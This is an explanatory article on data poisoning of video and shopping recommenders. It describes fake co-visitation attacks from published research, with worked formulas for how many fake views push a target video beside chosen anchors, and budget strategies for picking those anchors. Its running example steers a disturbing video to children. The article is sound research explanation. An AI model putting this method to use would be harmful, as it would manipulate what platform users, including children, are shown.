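# Data poisoning of recommender systems: how fake viewing steers content to chosen audiences

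## How recommenders learn from what people watch

A recommender system is software that picks which items to show each user, such as the next video in a feed. On video platforms, it learns what to pick mostly from what people have watched. This leaves it open to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false data to what the system learns from to make it behave as the attacker wants.

An attacker who controls a few hundred accounts can have each of them repeatedly play a popular cartoon and then a disturbing video that almost nobody has found. The platform's records then contain thousands of sessions that include both. Because the recommender treats videos that people watch in one sitting as related, it begins to offer the disturbing video to children who have just finished the cartoon. The attacker can do this just by playing videos, without breaking into any system.

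The cartoon example is invented, but the method has worked on YouTube. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) describes scripts, run on a single computer of moderate power, that visited chosen pairs of YouTube videos together. Within three weeks the scripts had promoted 20 target videos. On average, each appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which had over 600,000 views between them. These figures are good evidence for the mechanism, but YouTube has since rebuilt much of its recommender, so they are weak evidence about the service today. Researchers still build on the idea. In the laboratory attack described in *IndirectAD* (2025), the attacker first promotes a "trigger" item close to users' existing tastes, then adds records in which the trigger and target occur together, so that the trigger's success carries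 over to the target.

### What a view is worth as evidence

Recommenders learn from interaction data, the record of what users watched, clicked, liked, rated or skipped. According to its help page, YouTube uses more than 80 billion signals a day, including watch and search history, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, the "Not interested" button and satisfaction surveys. Its homepage relies primarily on a person's watch history, while the suggestion of what to play next depends mainly on the video now playing. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, the entry for each recent video includes the creator, the time, how long the user played the video, the video's length, and any like, follow, forward, dislike or comment, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

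Recommenders learn mostly from behaviour rather than stated opinions, and behaviour is hard to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes this problem for a television recommender built without ratings. A television may be tuned to a channel while the viewer is asleep, or someone may watch a programme only because it came on after the last one. Not watching is even less informative, since the person may never have heard of the show.

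A purchase is also an imperfect sign of what someone likes, since it may be a gift or a disappointment, but the buyer has at least paid for it. A view takes a genuine user some time, but often no decision. Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *TokenMinds* that people browse YouTube's feed of short videos continuously, without clicking to start each one. The difference is even greater for someone running fake accounts, who normally has to pay for each false purchase but needs only a little machine time for a false view.

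Platforms make up for weak evidence with quantity. Hu and colleagues separated whether a person seems to like a show from how confident the system should be about that. Any viewing counted as a sign of liking, and the amount of viewing set the confidence. With the setting they found to work well, a show that a person had never watched had a weight of 1, a show watched once in full had 41, and a show watched twice had 81. This is sensible for genuine viewers, because one viewing may be chance and a weekly habit probably isn't. But a fake account can also raise a show's weight by playing it repeatedly, which takes almost no effort.

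Newer systems learn more selectively from views. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) at YouTube and Google DeepMind score each click with a hand-designed measure of its value and draw training examples according to that score. A click that leads nowhere should therefore count for less than one that leads to somebody watching and enjoying the video. This presumably makes useful fake views harder to produce, but the system still learns from records of behaviour.

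### Learning about one person from everyone else

Nearly all recommenders that learn from what people watch are based on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's interest from the behaviour of people with similar histories. Suppose many people who watch bread-making and bicycle repair also watch a series about canal boats. A newcomer who watches bread-making and bicycle repair will soon see the canal boat series on the homepage. The calculation doesn't require any information about the subject of the series. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since the same software can handle films, shoes or songs. It also means the software has no basis for recommending a new item that nobody has watched yet.

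If a child's recommendations depend on what strangers watched, an attacker can poison them without access to the child's account. The attacker can do this by watching videos from one other account, or from several hundred.

Recommenders extract these patterns in several ways, and large platforms run more than one at once. The simplest is to count co-visitations, which means keeping a tally, for every pair of videos, of how often the same user visits both in one session. The system then discounts the tally by the popularity of the videos, because otherwise a worldwide hit would appear beside everything. Yang and colleagues point out that, of two videos with the same tally, the less popular one therefore ranks higher. For this reason, YouTube excluded videos below a minimum popularity. Counting is still in use. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists item-to-item collaborative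 filtering among the methods that supply candidates on each request in the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping service.

A second approach learns an embedding, a list of numbers for each user or item, so that users and items that match well get high scores. The system of Hu and colleagues used between 20 and 200 numbers per list. It recalculated every user's numbers with the items' held fixed, then every item's with the users' held fixed, and repeated this about ten times until the numbers settled. An embedding can connect two videos even if nobody has watched both, provided that similar people watched each of them. Liu and colleagues use 1,152 numbers per YouTube user. When they randomly dropped some watches from a person's history, the new embedding had a similarity of 0.993 to the old one, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction, compared with an average of 0.761 to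 a random other user's embedding.

The third approach is the sequential recommender, a model that predicts the next item from the order of those a user has already watched. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model takes as input roughly the last 100 watches, along with facts about the user and the current video, and learns to predict the next watch. Such a model learns something different from a history in which the cartoon comes before the disturbing video than from one in which it comes after.

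These approaches overlap in practice. In a system that Google built on a large language model, He and colleagues give every video a short code derived from its content, and they train the codes to be similar for videos that people often watch together. When they removed that part of the training, the model found the right video among its ten best guesses 12.6% of the time instead of 14.4%. Co-viewing therefore still shapes the system, but false co-visitations probably have less effect there than in a plain tally, because each code comes from the video's own content.

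### From billions of videos to a handful

A platform with billions of videos cannot run its best model on all of them each time somebody opens the app, so it works in stages. Retrieval, or candidate generation, uses quick methods to find hundreds of videos that might suit the user. Ranking then applies a slower, more accurate model to that shortlist to decide what the user sees. On the short-video platform in *GoalRank* (2025), which has over half a billion daily users, retrieval selects 120 candidates from a pool of tens of millions, and ranking picks six to show. Many services add a step between the two. *RADAR* (2025) describes a typical funnel for video platforms in which retrieval supplies about a thousand videos, a "pre-ranker" cuts them to the low hundreds, and the full ranker puts those in order.

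YouTube's current system uses a model that had been running on all of the site's traffic for more than nine months when Liu and colleagues described it in June 2026. The model reads up to a few thousand of a person's recent watches, including both long and short videos, along with their 50 latest searches, all in chronological order. In training, it learns to predict up to 15 videos that the person watched over the following 24 hours, and videos that satisfied viewers are more likely to be used as examples. It turns each person's history into an embedding and 40 short codes that stand for things the person may want next. The system stores both and refreshes them about once a day, so that other models can look them up instantly. The rankers use the embedding and the codes, and some retrieval models also use the embedding. A false association learned by this one model could therefore affect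 both retrieval and ranking.

Recommenders still usually work in separate stages, as Taobao's feed did in 2026, but a single model can replace those stages. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, by June 2025 Kuaishou was using one to generate recommendations directly for about a quarter of the requests in its main apps.

A target item has to pass two stages, retrieval and ranking. Retrieval is easier to get through because the platform runs several methods side by side and merges their results, so a video picked by any one of them becomes a candidate. It then has to outscore the other candidates in ranking. A good ranker will often reject a video that doesn't belong among the candidates, but it may score unfamiliar material too high because it learns overwhelmingly from items that users were actually shown. Fan and colleagues found that Taobao's ranker predicted about 15% more clicks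 than occurred for categories a user had not recently been shown, against 4% more for familiar categories. When the ranker has little data on a particular person and a particular kind of video, its prediction shifts towards the one for the average viewer of that kind of video, who likes it more than this person does.

According to YouTube's guidance on its recommendations, the system learns from whether viewers choose to click, watch or positively engage with a video when it is offered. These reactions are logged and become the next training data. Retraining is close to continuous. Liu and colleagues train on the latest daily data, hundreds of millions of examples a day. *OneLoc* (2025) describes a recommender for local shops and services at Kuaishou, whose training program takes in user logs as a stream and periodically sends updated settings to the live servers. A fake view can therefore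 enter the training data within a day or so. Genuine viewers' reactions enter the same way and may strengthen or weaken its effect.

A few hundred fake accounts can affect what a recommender learns about an obscure video, even though their viewing is a negligible share of the hundreds of millions of examples the system receives each day. What the system learns about such a video depends heavily on the records that mention it. If only fifty genuine people have ever watched the video, a few hundred fake accounts make up most of its audience.

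### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attack's success by its hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose recommendation list contains the target item. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) defines success this way, using lists of a fixed length after the attack.

Suppose a service shows ten videos to each of its 1,000 genuine users. Before the attack, the target video appears in two of these 1,000 lists, a hit ratio of 0.2%. After the attack, it appears in 30, a hit ratio of 3%. If the service showed only the top five videos, perhaps 12 of those 30 lists would still include the target, and the hit ratio would be 1.2%. Hit ratios for lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

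The overall hit ratio can also hide how well an attack works on its intended audience. If 100 of the 1,000 users regularly watch the cartoon and account for 25 of the 30 hits, the hit ratio is 25% for them and about 0.6% for the other 900 users, compared with 3% overall.

A hit also means only that the video appeared on a user's list, and the user may scroll past it. When an experiment tests a single model on its own, the list is that model's output. On a large platform, that output might be only a set of candidates for a ranker to sort. A hit ratio of 3% in such an experiment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 3% of a real platform's users would see the video.

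None of the systems described here has direct data on why a video was played. A log can record the account, the video, the time and the seconds played. A model with more computing power can find subtler patterns in those entries, but they don't include the motive. Hu and colleagues wrote of their television audience that "we can only guess their preferences and true motives", though they were thinking of viewers who had fallen asleep rather than attackers. The same pair of entries can come from a child who moves from the cartoon to the disturbing video out of curiosity, or from a script that plays both to link them.

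## What counts as poisoning a recommender

A viewing log doesn't show motives, so a definition of poisoning has to draw on facts from outside the log, such as who produced the entries and why.

The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the platform trains its model on the genuine data and the attacker's data together, choosing the settings that best predict the combined data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the added data so that the resulting model best serves the attacker's purpose. The attacker therefore has to judge each possible batch of fake viewing by the model it would produce. Few attackers can run the platform's own model, so many train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and test their data on that.

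A fan club that agreed to play the same song would fit the formula as well as a network of bots would, because the formula has no term for honesty.

### The four parts of a promotion attack

Researchers describe a promotion attack with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, what the attacker can inject and how much of it. In the cartoon example, the goal is to get the disturbing video recommended to children who watch the cartoon. The attacker might know only what any visitor to the site can see, and might be able to create at most 300 accounts and play 20 videos from each.

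A poisoning attack has a target item and an intended audience. Yang and colleagues aimed to reach as many users as possible. *IndirectAD* measures the hit ratio within a chosen group of users. In *AlignPoison* (2026), the attacker also wants the recommender to offer the target after a user has visited a particular trigger item.

An attack's effect depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Yang and colleagues compared three levels of knowledge. An attacker with high knowledge has the platform's own co-visitation counts and the minimum popularity a video needs to be recommended, perhaps bought from an insider. An attacker with medium knowledge has only the public suggestion lists and view counts, and one with low knowledge has only the lists. In a simulated service with 100,000 items, the low-knowledge attack still had almost a third of the effect of the high-knowledge one.

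Many experiments give the attacker generous access to data. *Spattack* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker has the complete history of who interacted with what, which platforms usually keep private. *IndirectAD* assumes that the attacker has only public or partial data, from the same platform or a similar one, and uses it to train a surrogate model. Results that depend on full knowledge are best read as a worst case.

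Most attackers in this literature can add accounts and activity but cannot delete genuine users' activity. If a service trains its recommender partly on users' own devices, which send back adjustments to the model instead of viewing records, an attacker can send false adjustments. Wang and colleagues call this model poisoning. Fake viewing is the concern on platforms that collect everyone's records and train centrally.

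*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) defines the attacker's budget as the number of fake accounts and the number of items each one interacts with. An experiment should report both, because 300 accounts produce 6,000 false records with 20 plays each and 60,000 with 200 plays each. Yang and colleagues counted fake co-visitations instead, and limited their simulated attacker to 5,000. They point out that such a limit also suits a commercial service, because a client with a fixed sum can buy only a limited number of co-visitations.

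### Promoting, demoting and spoiling

An attacker may want people to see less of an item, such as a competitor's video. Since the attacker cannot erase the genuine co-visitations that put the video on a recommendation list, Yang and colleagues demote it by promoting other videos above it. If the video is third in a list of five, the attacker has to move the fourth, fifth and sixth videos above it to push it off the list. One demotion can therefore take as much effort as several promotions.

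Other attacks aim to make all of a service's recommendations worse. They have no target item, so researchers measure the fall in the recommender's overall accuracy instead of a hit ratio. Wang and colleagues attribute these attacks mainly to rival platforms, and promotion and demotion to individual sellers. *Spattack* describes attacks on particular items as usually more harmful in practice, because they can go unnoticed. Bad recommendations throughout a service give its users and engineers an obvious reason to investigate, while one misplaced video does not.

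### Whose data changes, and who sees the result

Several other practices put a chosen video in front of people. To distinguish them from poisoning with fake accounts, it helps to ask whose data has changed and whose recommendations change as a result.

The most closely related attack targets one person's history. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that a web page could make a visitor's browser send requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon in the background. The service recorded these requests as the visitor's own viewing or searching and personalised its results to match.

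On YouTube, researchers picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and tried to promote 25 videos from each. They planted related videos in the histories of new accounts, then played 114 other videos from each account. YouTube kept two places beside each video for personal recommendations, and the promoted videos filled both every time. The method was less reliable on accounts with real histories. Of 22 volunteers with long-standing accounts, 14 found a promoted video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. Accounts with longer histories tended to be harder to influence, but the method still worked nearly 80% of the time on one with almost 3,500 earlier views.

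Google's search results were harder to manipulate. Planted searches raised 371 (44%) of 846 results already on the front page, but the effect lasted for at most ten minutes or four further searches. A version designed to last raised only 17% of front-page results. Of 100 sampled pages that it raised, 72 kept their gains after 60 more searches. On Amazon, Xing and colleagues tried to promote the 100 best-selling products in each of 32 categories, and on average about 78% appeared among the victim's recommendations. Obscure products appeared less often, probably because Amazon's records linked few other products to them.

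These results are old, and each service could have blocked the method fairly simply. They matter here because the false history belonged to the victim, and only the victim saw the effect. When the researchers signed in with new accounts they had not manipulated, their newly uploaded videos did not appear. To reach a million people this way, an attacker has to get each of them to load the page, which a co-visitation attack does not require.

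The boundary isn't sharp, though. To promote a brand-new video, Xing and colleagues first asked volunteers to watch two of the researchers' own videos in succession. Fewer than 70 such viewings were enough for YouTube to connect the two. That step changed the shared record, as a co-visitation attack does. A planted history may also become a training example on a platform that learns from everybody's viewing, although it would be one among a great many.

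Changing an item's text is also poisoning, though it needs no fake viewing. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) edited the titles of articles people had already read, replacing single words with words from the target article's title. They left all accounts and clicks unchanged. When the recommender is retrained, it learns that these readers choose articles with such words in the title, so it ranks the target higher.

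Zhang and colleagues tried this on a public set of news-reading records, with 500 target articles and at most 30 word replacements per attack. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the target's position in each user's list. Across three recommenders, it rose from 0.15–0.19 to 0.29–0.33. In the best case, this was roughly equivalent to a move from sixth place to third. Random replacements made little difference, so the choice of words mattered. But the attacker could see every user's reading history and rewrite articles after publication. An insider, or someone who has broken into a news site, is much more likely to have that access than an outsider with fake accounts.

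Buying views is easy to confuse with poisoning because a false view can both raise a video's public view count and enter the data from which the recommender learns. In 2013, Xing and colleagues found sellers offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15. Such a purchase might make a video look popular without changing any recommendations, if the platform keeps the views out of its training data. False views can also change recommendations without making a video look popular. The viewings that linked the researchers' own two videos left their view counts too low for that.

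American law treats faking popularity differently from manipulating a recommender. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned the trade in fake "indicators of social media influence", such as followers, views and likes. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers measures that the public uses to judge how influential someone is. A consumer group asked the agency to include hidden measures of engagement faked to gain an algorithmic advantage, but the agency declined, saying these were outside the scope of its rulemaking. The ban also applies to buyers only if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, according to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025). Fake viewing that influences a recommender without misleading anybody about popularity may therefore fall outside this rule.

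A company that pays a popular creator to praise its product adds no false viewing, because real people watch the video and the recommender's data correctly shows that they did. The payment may mislead the audience about why the creator praises the product, but that is a disclosure problem, which the FTC handles under separate guidance. Paid influencers, like those in Romania's 2024 presidential election, therefore need a different remedy from fake accounts.

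A platform's own staff also don't need false data to promote a video, since they can raise its score or place it in people's feeds directly. But an employee who passes the co-visitation tally to an outsider gives a poisoning attacker the high knowledge that Yang and colleagues described.

Recommendations can also become lopsided when everybody behaves honestly. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, trained a music recommender on playlists made by Spotify users, and 80% of its recommendations went to 10% of the artists. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, explain mathematically how such neglect can arise. A recommender that fills in people's unknown preferences keeps the strongest patterns in the data and drops the weakest. If a small group likes things that hardly anyone else likes, the system may drop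 those tastes and recommend the majority's favourites to the group instead. A regulator that objects to this narrowing is objecting to the platform's design, since nobody has tampered with the data.

### When the accounts belong to real fans

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's main experiment is harder to classify as poisoning. They asked whether fans of a little-known artist could get a new song recommended to strangers by adding it to their own playlists. Each fan inserted the song once and changed nothing else. The researchers called this an authenticity constraint, because the playlist remained something its owner would want to hear. They used a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on playlists from a public collection of one million Spotify playlists.

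They measured amplification, which is the share of other people's playlists for which the system newly recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed. A value of 1 means that the two shares are equal. Putting the song at the end or at a fixed early position achieved almost nothing. Small groups did much better when each fan put the song straight after the rarest song in the playlist. Few other playlists contain the rare song, so a single insertion can supply most of the model's evidence about what should follow it. Changing as few as 60 playlists, less than 0.01% of the data, produced amplification of up to 25. At best, the song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data.

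These ratios can be high even when the song reaches few playlists. If 60 playlists in a million produce an amplification of 25, the song reaches about 0.15% of playlists. Larger groups gained fewer recommendations per playlist they contributed, but the song reached far more playlists overall. A group with about 2% of all playlists used a different placement, putting the song just before popular songs. Its amplification was around 10, so the system recommended the song for roughly one playlist in five. The experiment used stored playlists from 2010 to 2017, so it does not establish what a live service would do.

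All four parts of a promotion attack are present. The fans have a target song and an audience of strangers, they know roughly how popular other songs are, they can edit playlists, and they have a limited number of playlists to edit. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) says that, among the attacks security researchers study, this kind of coordination is closest to targeted poisoning. It can also be called poisoning because the fans choose the song's position by a calculation about the model rather than by anybody's taste in running orders, and because strangers receive recommendations they would not otherwise have had, while other artists lose those places. The method also works for people with worse motives. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person who controls many playlists, or an artist who is already famous, could use it, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) also acknowledges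 that collective action has malicious uses.

Fan campaigns have a claim to legitimacy because the participants are real users editing their own playlists to support a song they want others to hear. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) acknowledges that collective action technically resembles poisoning but describes it as "not inherently adversarial", since it often has constructive aims. The harm to others also seems small. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's new recommendations displaced something relevant to the listener, and no particular artist lost much more than the rest. If the recommender already gives most of the exposure to a tenth of the artists, the fans can fairly argue that they are correcting a fault.

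Fedorova and colleagues go further and argue that such campaigns can help other users and the platform itself. They had in mind movements such as the one on TikTok in which readers deliberately engage with books by marginalised authors. In their survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had at some point watched, liked or avoided something to influence other people's feeds. They also simulated a campaign with records from Goodreads, a site where readers list their books. In the simulation, 80% of the readers of popular books each added one of ten neglected books to their shelves and engaged with older books by some of the same authors. Before the campaign, the recommender picked the neglected book for between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had in fact chosen it, depending on the author. Afterwards it did so for at least 90%, and its overall accuracy barely changed.

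This is good evidence that coordinated false signals can improve recommendations, although there were only 10 to 26 test readers per author and few real campaigns could enlist 80% of any group. Fedorova and colleagues also show that a platform which values accurate recommendations gains when the campaign makes them more accurate. Their finding that a platform which values engagement gains is less convincing, because they count the campaigners' own insincere activity as engagement, and by that measure a network of bots would benefit the platform too.

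False identity is a better criterion for poisoning than coordination, since friends who recommend a song to one another are also coordinating. Sixty fans with one playlist each and one person with sixty playlists could enter identical data and produce the same trained model. But collaborative filtering treats those playlists as evidence about sixty people's tastes, even when they all come from one person. The FTC's definition of a fake indicator is similar. According to BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators of Social Media*, it covers activity from bots, hijacked accounts and accounts with no real individual behind them.

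The same definition extends to anything else that does not reflect a real person's "activities, opinions, findings, or experiences", so it also covers a second kind of deception, in which real people fake their behaviour. A fan who adds a favourite song to a playlist gives the recommender accurate information about their taste, even if they choose its position tactically, while someone who leaves the song playing all night on a silent phone does not. The Goodreads campaigners fall in between, because they are real readers who shelve books they may have no wish to read. Fedorova and colleagues call such signals untruthful, which makes the Goodreads campaign closer to poisoning than the playlist experiment is, even though the campaign served its audience well.

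Whether viewing data poisons a recommender is a separate question from whether it harms viewers. Fake accounts that steered children towards an excellent nature film would still be feeding the recommender false data. A group of real people could use their own accounts to tie the disturbing video to the cartoon, and the children who saw it would be no better off than if the accounts had been fake. A platform that wants to protect those children has reason to act whether the accounts are real or fake, but if it relies only on patterns in its logs, it may mistake ordinary fans for bots.

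## Linking two videos by watching them together

A recommender that counts co-visitations is the easiest kind for an attacker to analyse, because it uses a single formula. Anyone who knows the numbers in the formula can calculate how many fake views a promotion needs. Yang and colleagues worked out this calculation and tested it on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

### The graph and the similarity score

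The system stores its counts in a co-visitation graph, a network in which each point is a video. Each point records the video's total views, and a line joining two videos records their number of co-visitations.

From these numbers, the system calculates how closely two videos, i and j, belong together:

s_ij = w_ij / f(w_i, w_j)

Here s_ij is the similarity score, w_ij is the number of co-visitations between the two videos, and w_i and w_j are their total views. The function f adjusts the score for the videos' popularity. YouTube used the product w_i × w_j, according to *The YouTube video recommendation system*, a 2010 Google paper. Amazon's published method amounts to using the square root of that product.

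The system fills the list beside video i by scoring the videos joined to it and showing those with the highest scores. YouTube's choice of f divides every candidate's score by the same w_i, so w_i doesn't affect their order. The order depends on w_ij / w_j, the share of video j's views that came in a session with video i.

Suppose a nursery-rhyme compilation has two million views, 40,000 of them in a session with the cartoon, so its share is 2%. A drawing tutorial about the cartoon's characters has 1,000 views, 100 of them with the cartoon, so its share is 10%. The tutorial ranks higher, even though viewers watched the compilation with the cartoon in 400 times as many sessions. This is often sensible, because people who watch the tutorial probably like the cartoon, while all sorts of people watch the compilation.

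The formula overrates videos with very few views. If one person plays the cartoon and then a video nobody else has watched, that video's share is 100%, the highest possible. The cartoon's list could therefore fill with videos that had one view each. YouTube prevented this by requiring a minimum number of views. This requirement keeps out accidental matches better than it stops attackers, because each fake co-visitation also adds a view to the target, helping it reach the minimum.

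### How many fake co-visitations it takes

Suppose an attacker wants a target video to appear on the list beside an anchor, a video that the intended audience already watches. The target has 400 views, none of them in a session with the anchor. To get on the list, it has to outscore the last video there, which has 5,000 views, 500 of them in sessions with the anchor.

The attacker plays the anchor and the target together m times. The anchor's views rise from w_a to w_a + m, the target's views rise to 400 + m, and the two now have m co-visitations. The target overtakes the last video on the list when

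m / [(w_a + m) × (400 + m)] > 500 / [(w_a + m) × 5,000]

The anchor's own views, w_a + m, appear on both sides and cancel out:

m / (400 + m) > 500 / 5,000 = 0.1

This gives m > 40 + 0.1m, so 0.9m > 40 and m > 44.4. The attacker needs 45 fake co-visitations.

If the service recommends only videos with at least 500 views, 45 fake views are too few, because the target would have only 445 views in total. The attacker needs 100 fake views to reach the minimum, more than twice as many as without it. At that point, 20% of the target's views have come with the anchor, twice the share of the video it has to beat.

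The same steps give a general rule. Let q be the share that the target has to beat, w_t the target's views before the attack, and w_at any co-visitations it already has with the anchor. The attacker then needs

m > (q × w_t − w_at) / (1 − q)

as well as enough views to reach the floor. The calculation assumes that genuine viewers don't add many co-visitations to the rival video while the attack is under way.

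Because the anchor's popularity cancels out, an anchor with ten million views needs no more fake co-visitations than one with ten thousand if the last video on each list has the same share. In practice the shares differ, and Yang and colleagues found in their YouTube test that more popular anchors needed more fake co-visitations. They explain that the videos listed beside a popular anchor tend to be popular too, and to have many co-visitations with it.

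Amazon's version of the formula makes the same attack harder. The condition becomes m / √(400 + m) > 500 / √5,000, so the attacker needs 169 fake co-visitations instead of 45. The number rises because the square root gives an obscure item less of an advantage.

The calculation also applies only to a single anchor. Suppose there is no floor, and the attacker creates 45 co-visitations with each of two anchors like the one above. The target then has 490 views, and 45 is 9.2% of them, so the target doesn't reach either list. The attacker would need 51 co-visitations with each anchor to reach both. Reaching the lists of ten such anchors would be impossible if each play of the target counts towards only one of them, because ten shares of more than 10% would exceed 100%.

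An attacker who wants to appear beside hundreds of videos therefore has to find anchors with weak competition or make one play of the target count towards several anchors. Yang and colleagues' formulas omit this interaction and so may underestimate how much fake viewing a large campaign needs.

### Choosing anchors on a fixed budget

An attacker who can create only a limited number of fake co-visitations has to choose which anchors to use them on. The most popular video may require all of them, though it is an obvious choice.

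Suppose the attacker can make 200 fake co-visitations. One anchor has 10,000 views and requires 180 of them. Three others have 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000 views and require 80, 60 and 50. The three smaller anchors together require 190 and have 15,000 views, so they are a better choice than the big one.

Yang and colleagues turn this choice into an optimisation problem. For each possible anchor j, they calculate m_j, the smallest number of fake co-visitations that would put the target high enough on the anchor's list. They estimate p_j, the chance that a random visit is to that anchor, as the anchor's share of all past views. This assumes that popular items will stay popular. The attacker then chooses the anchors that maximise the sum of p_j while keeping the sum of m_j within the budget.

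The sum of p_j is the probability that a random visit lands on a page where the target newly appears. Yang and colleagues count only appearances in the top k places of a list, because people are more likely to notice an item near the top. With a smaller k, each anchor requires more fake views, so an attacker can use fewer anchors for the same total number of fake views.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on the attacker's level of knowledge. With high knowledge, the attacker can calculate every m_j exactly. In simulation, this attack got the target onto the list of every anchor the attacker chose.

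With medium knowledge, the attacker estimates the floor from the least popular video on any collected list, and uses view counts and list positions to calculate an upper limit on the score to beat. Both estimates tend to be too high, so the attacker adds co-visitations gradually and stops when the target appears. The success rate was slightly lower than with high knowledge.

A low-knowledge attacker also has to estimate popularity from public information such as the number of reviews. If the target appears sooner than predicted, the attacker halves the estimate, and if it doesn't appear, the attacker doubles it. This trial and error wastes some of the budget on anchors that never work, so the success rate fell further. Conditions in the simulation were fairly favorable to this attacker, because the number of reviews had a correlation of 0.8 with popularity.

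At all three levels of knowledge, the optimised choice of anchors clearly beat two simpler strategies, attacking the most popular items first and picking anchors at random. The pattern of links between items made little difference. Yang and colleagues tried a graph in which every item had the same number of links, one in which new items linked to others at random, and one in which a few items had very many links.

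The effects were small in absolute terms. The simulated service had 100,000 items, each with 100 to 20,000 views, a list of ten recommendations and a floor of 500 views. Even with 10,000 fake co-visitations, the optimised attack showed a target in at most about 0.3% of random visits. That is still a lot for one item, equal to the visits to about 300 average items. The targets were also brand new, and because of the floor, the formula required at least 500 co-visitations for each anchor. An attack with the standard 5,000 could therefore use at most ten anchors.

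### Three weeks on live websites

For the live tests, Yang and colleagues picked 40 target items at random on each of the five sites, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating the numbers the sites did not publish, then attacked for three weeks. Every 12 hours their program checked the recommendation lists and revised its choice of anchors. It could replace an anchor if the attack had failed on it for two or more of these periods.

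On YouTube, the researchers collected about 100,000 videos and chose anchors with between 500 and 10,000 views. They avoided videos with more than a million views because those would have taken more time or computing power than they had. They looked for anchors that shared keywords or a category with the target, and counted a success when the target appeared among the first nine recommendations.

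The program made about 2,400 fake co-visitations every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 over three weeks. Yang and colleagues do not specify whether this rate applied to each target or to all 40 together. If all 40 shared it, each target received about 2,500 over the three weeks. If it applied to each target, the attack made 40 times as many fake co-visitations in total.

The recommendation lists changed 24 to 48 hours after the fake viewing. By the end, more than half of the anchors tried had worked, an average of more than 200 per promoted video. Demotion also worked for more than half, but it took more co-visitations, as expected.

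| Site | Items collected | List places counted | Fake co-visitations per 12 hours | Result for the average promoted item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | About 100,000 videos | 9 | About 2,400 | Appeared beside more than 200 anchors |
| eBay | Over 7,000 products | 5 | 2,400 | Fewer anchors tried than on YouTube, and a smaller share worked |
| Amazon | Not stated | 4 | 3,000 | Appeared beside fewer than 200 anchors |
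| Yelp | Over 4,000 restaurants | 3 | 3,000 | Appeared beside more than 20 anchors |
| LinkedIn | About 1,200 people | Not stated | Not stated | Appeared on about 15 more lists |

Results were weaker on the other sites for several reasons. eBay did not show how often people had viewed a product, so the program had to estimate the number and wasted some of its effort. eBay also seemed to give much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors.

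Amazon showed a list based on viewing only for products that had sold fewer than about five times in a certain period. Once a product sold more than that, Amazon switched to a list based on purchases. The researchers did not attempt fake purchases because they cost money. Their Amazon result also excludes products whose lists switched in this way.

Yelp recommended only restaurants in the same city, which left few possible anchors, and its lists had just three restaurants. Some restaurants always kept their positions. Yang and colleagues suspected that these were paid placements, or that Yelp also took reviews into account. On LinkedIn, the items were people, and the attack placed one person's profile beside others under "People Also Viewed".

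The five tests are strong evidence that false co-visitations could change real recommendations. The size of the effect is less certain, because Yang and colleagues do not report a comparison group of similar, untouched items. Recommendation lists also change on their own. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022), a study of fake views on YouTube, cites research by Roth and colleagues in which two thirds of suggestions stayed beside a given video for less than two days. Since each target resembled its anchors, it might have appeared beside a few of them anyway, although chance is unlikely to explain 200.

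The researchers recorded cumulative results on YouTube, so a target may not have been on all 200 lists on the same day. The anchors already had their 600,000 views, about 3,000 each on average, but nobody measured how many people later saw the target beside the anchors, or how many clicked on it.

### Reaching a chosen group of accounts

The attacks described so far put a target beside particular videos, where anyone who opened those videos might see it. Yang and colleagues also tested whether they could get a video onto the personal recommendation pages of chosen people.

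Under YouTube's 2010 design, personal recommendations came from the same graph. The system gathered the videos listed beside each one a person had watched and chose the best of them. To increase variety, it could also consider the videos listed beside those it had gathered. An attacker who knew some of the videos a person liked could therefore try to reach that person by linking another video to them.

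To avoid experimenting on real users, the researchers registered 25 accounts to represent the chosen group. Each account watched up to 100 random videos, liked some of them and subscribed to some of their channels. The attack used only these likes and subscriptions, which YouTube displayed publicly at the time, and not the full viewing history. The researchers counted the attack as successful for an account if a randomly chosen target video appeared among the ten videos on the first page of its recommendations.

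The researchers repeated the test with ten different targets. As they raised the number of fake co-visitations from 2,500 to 10,000, the target reached a growing share of the accounts. At 5,000 fake co-visitations, the share was smaller when they counted only the top five recommendations instead of the top 20.

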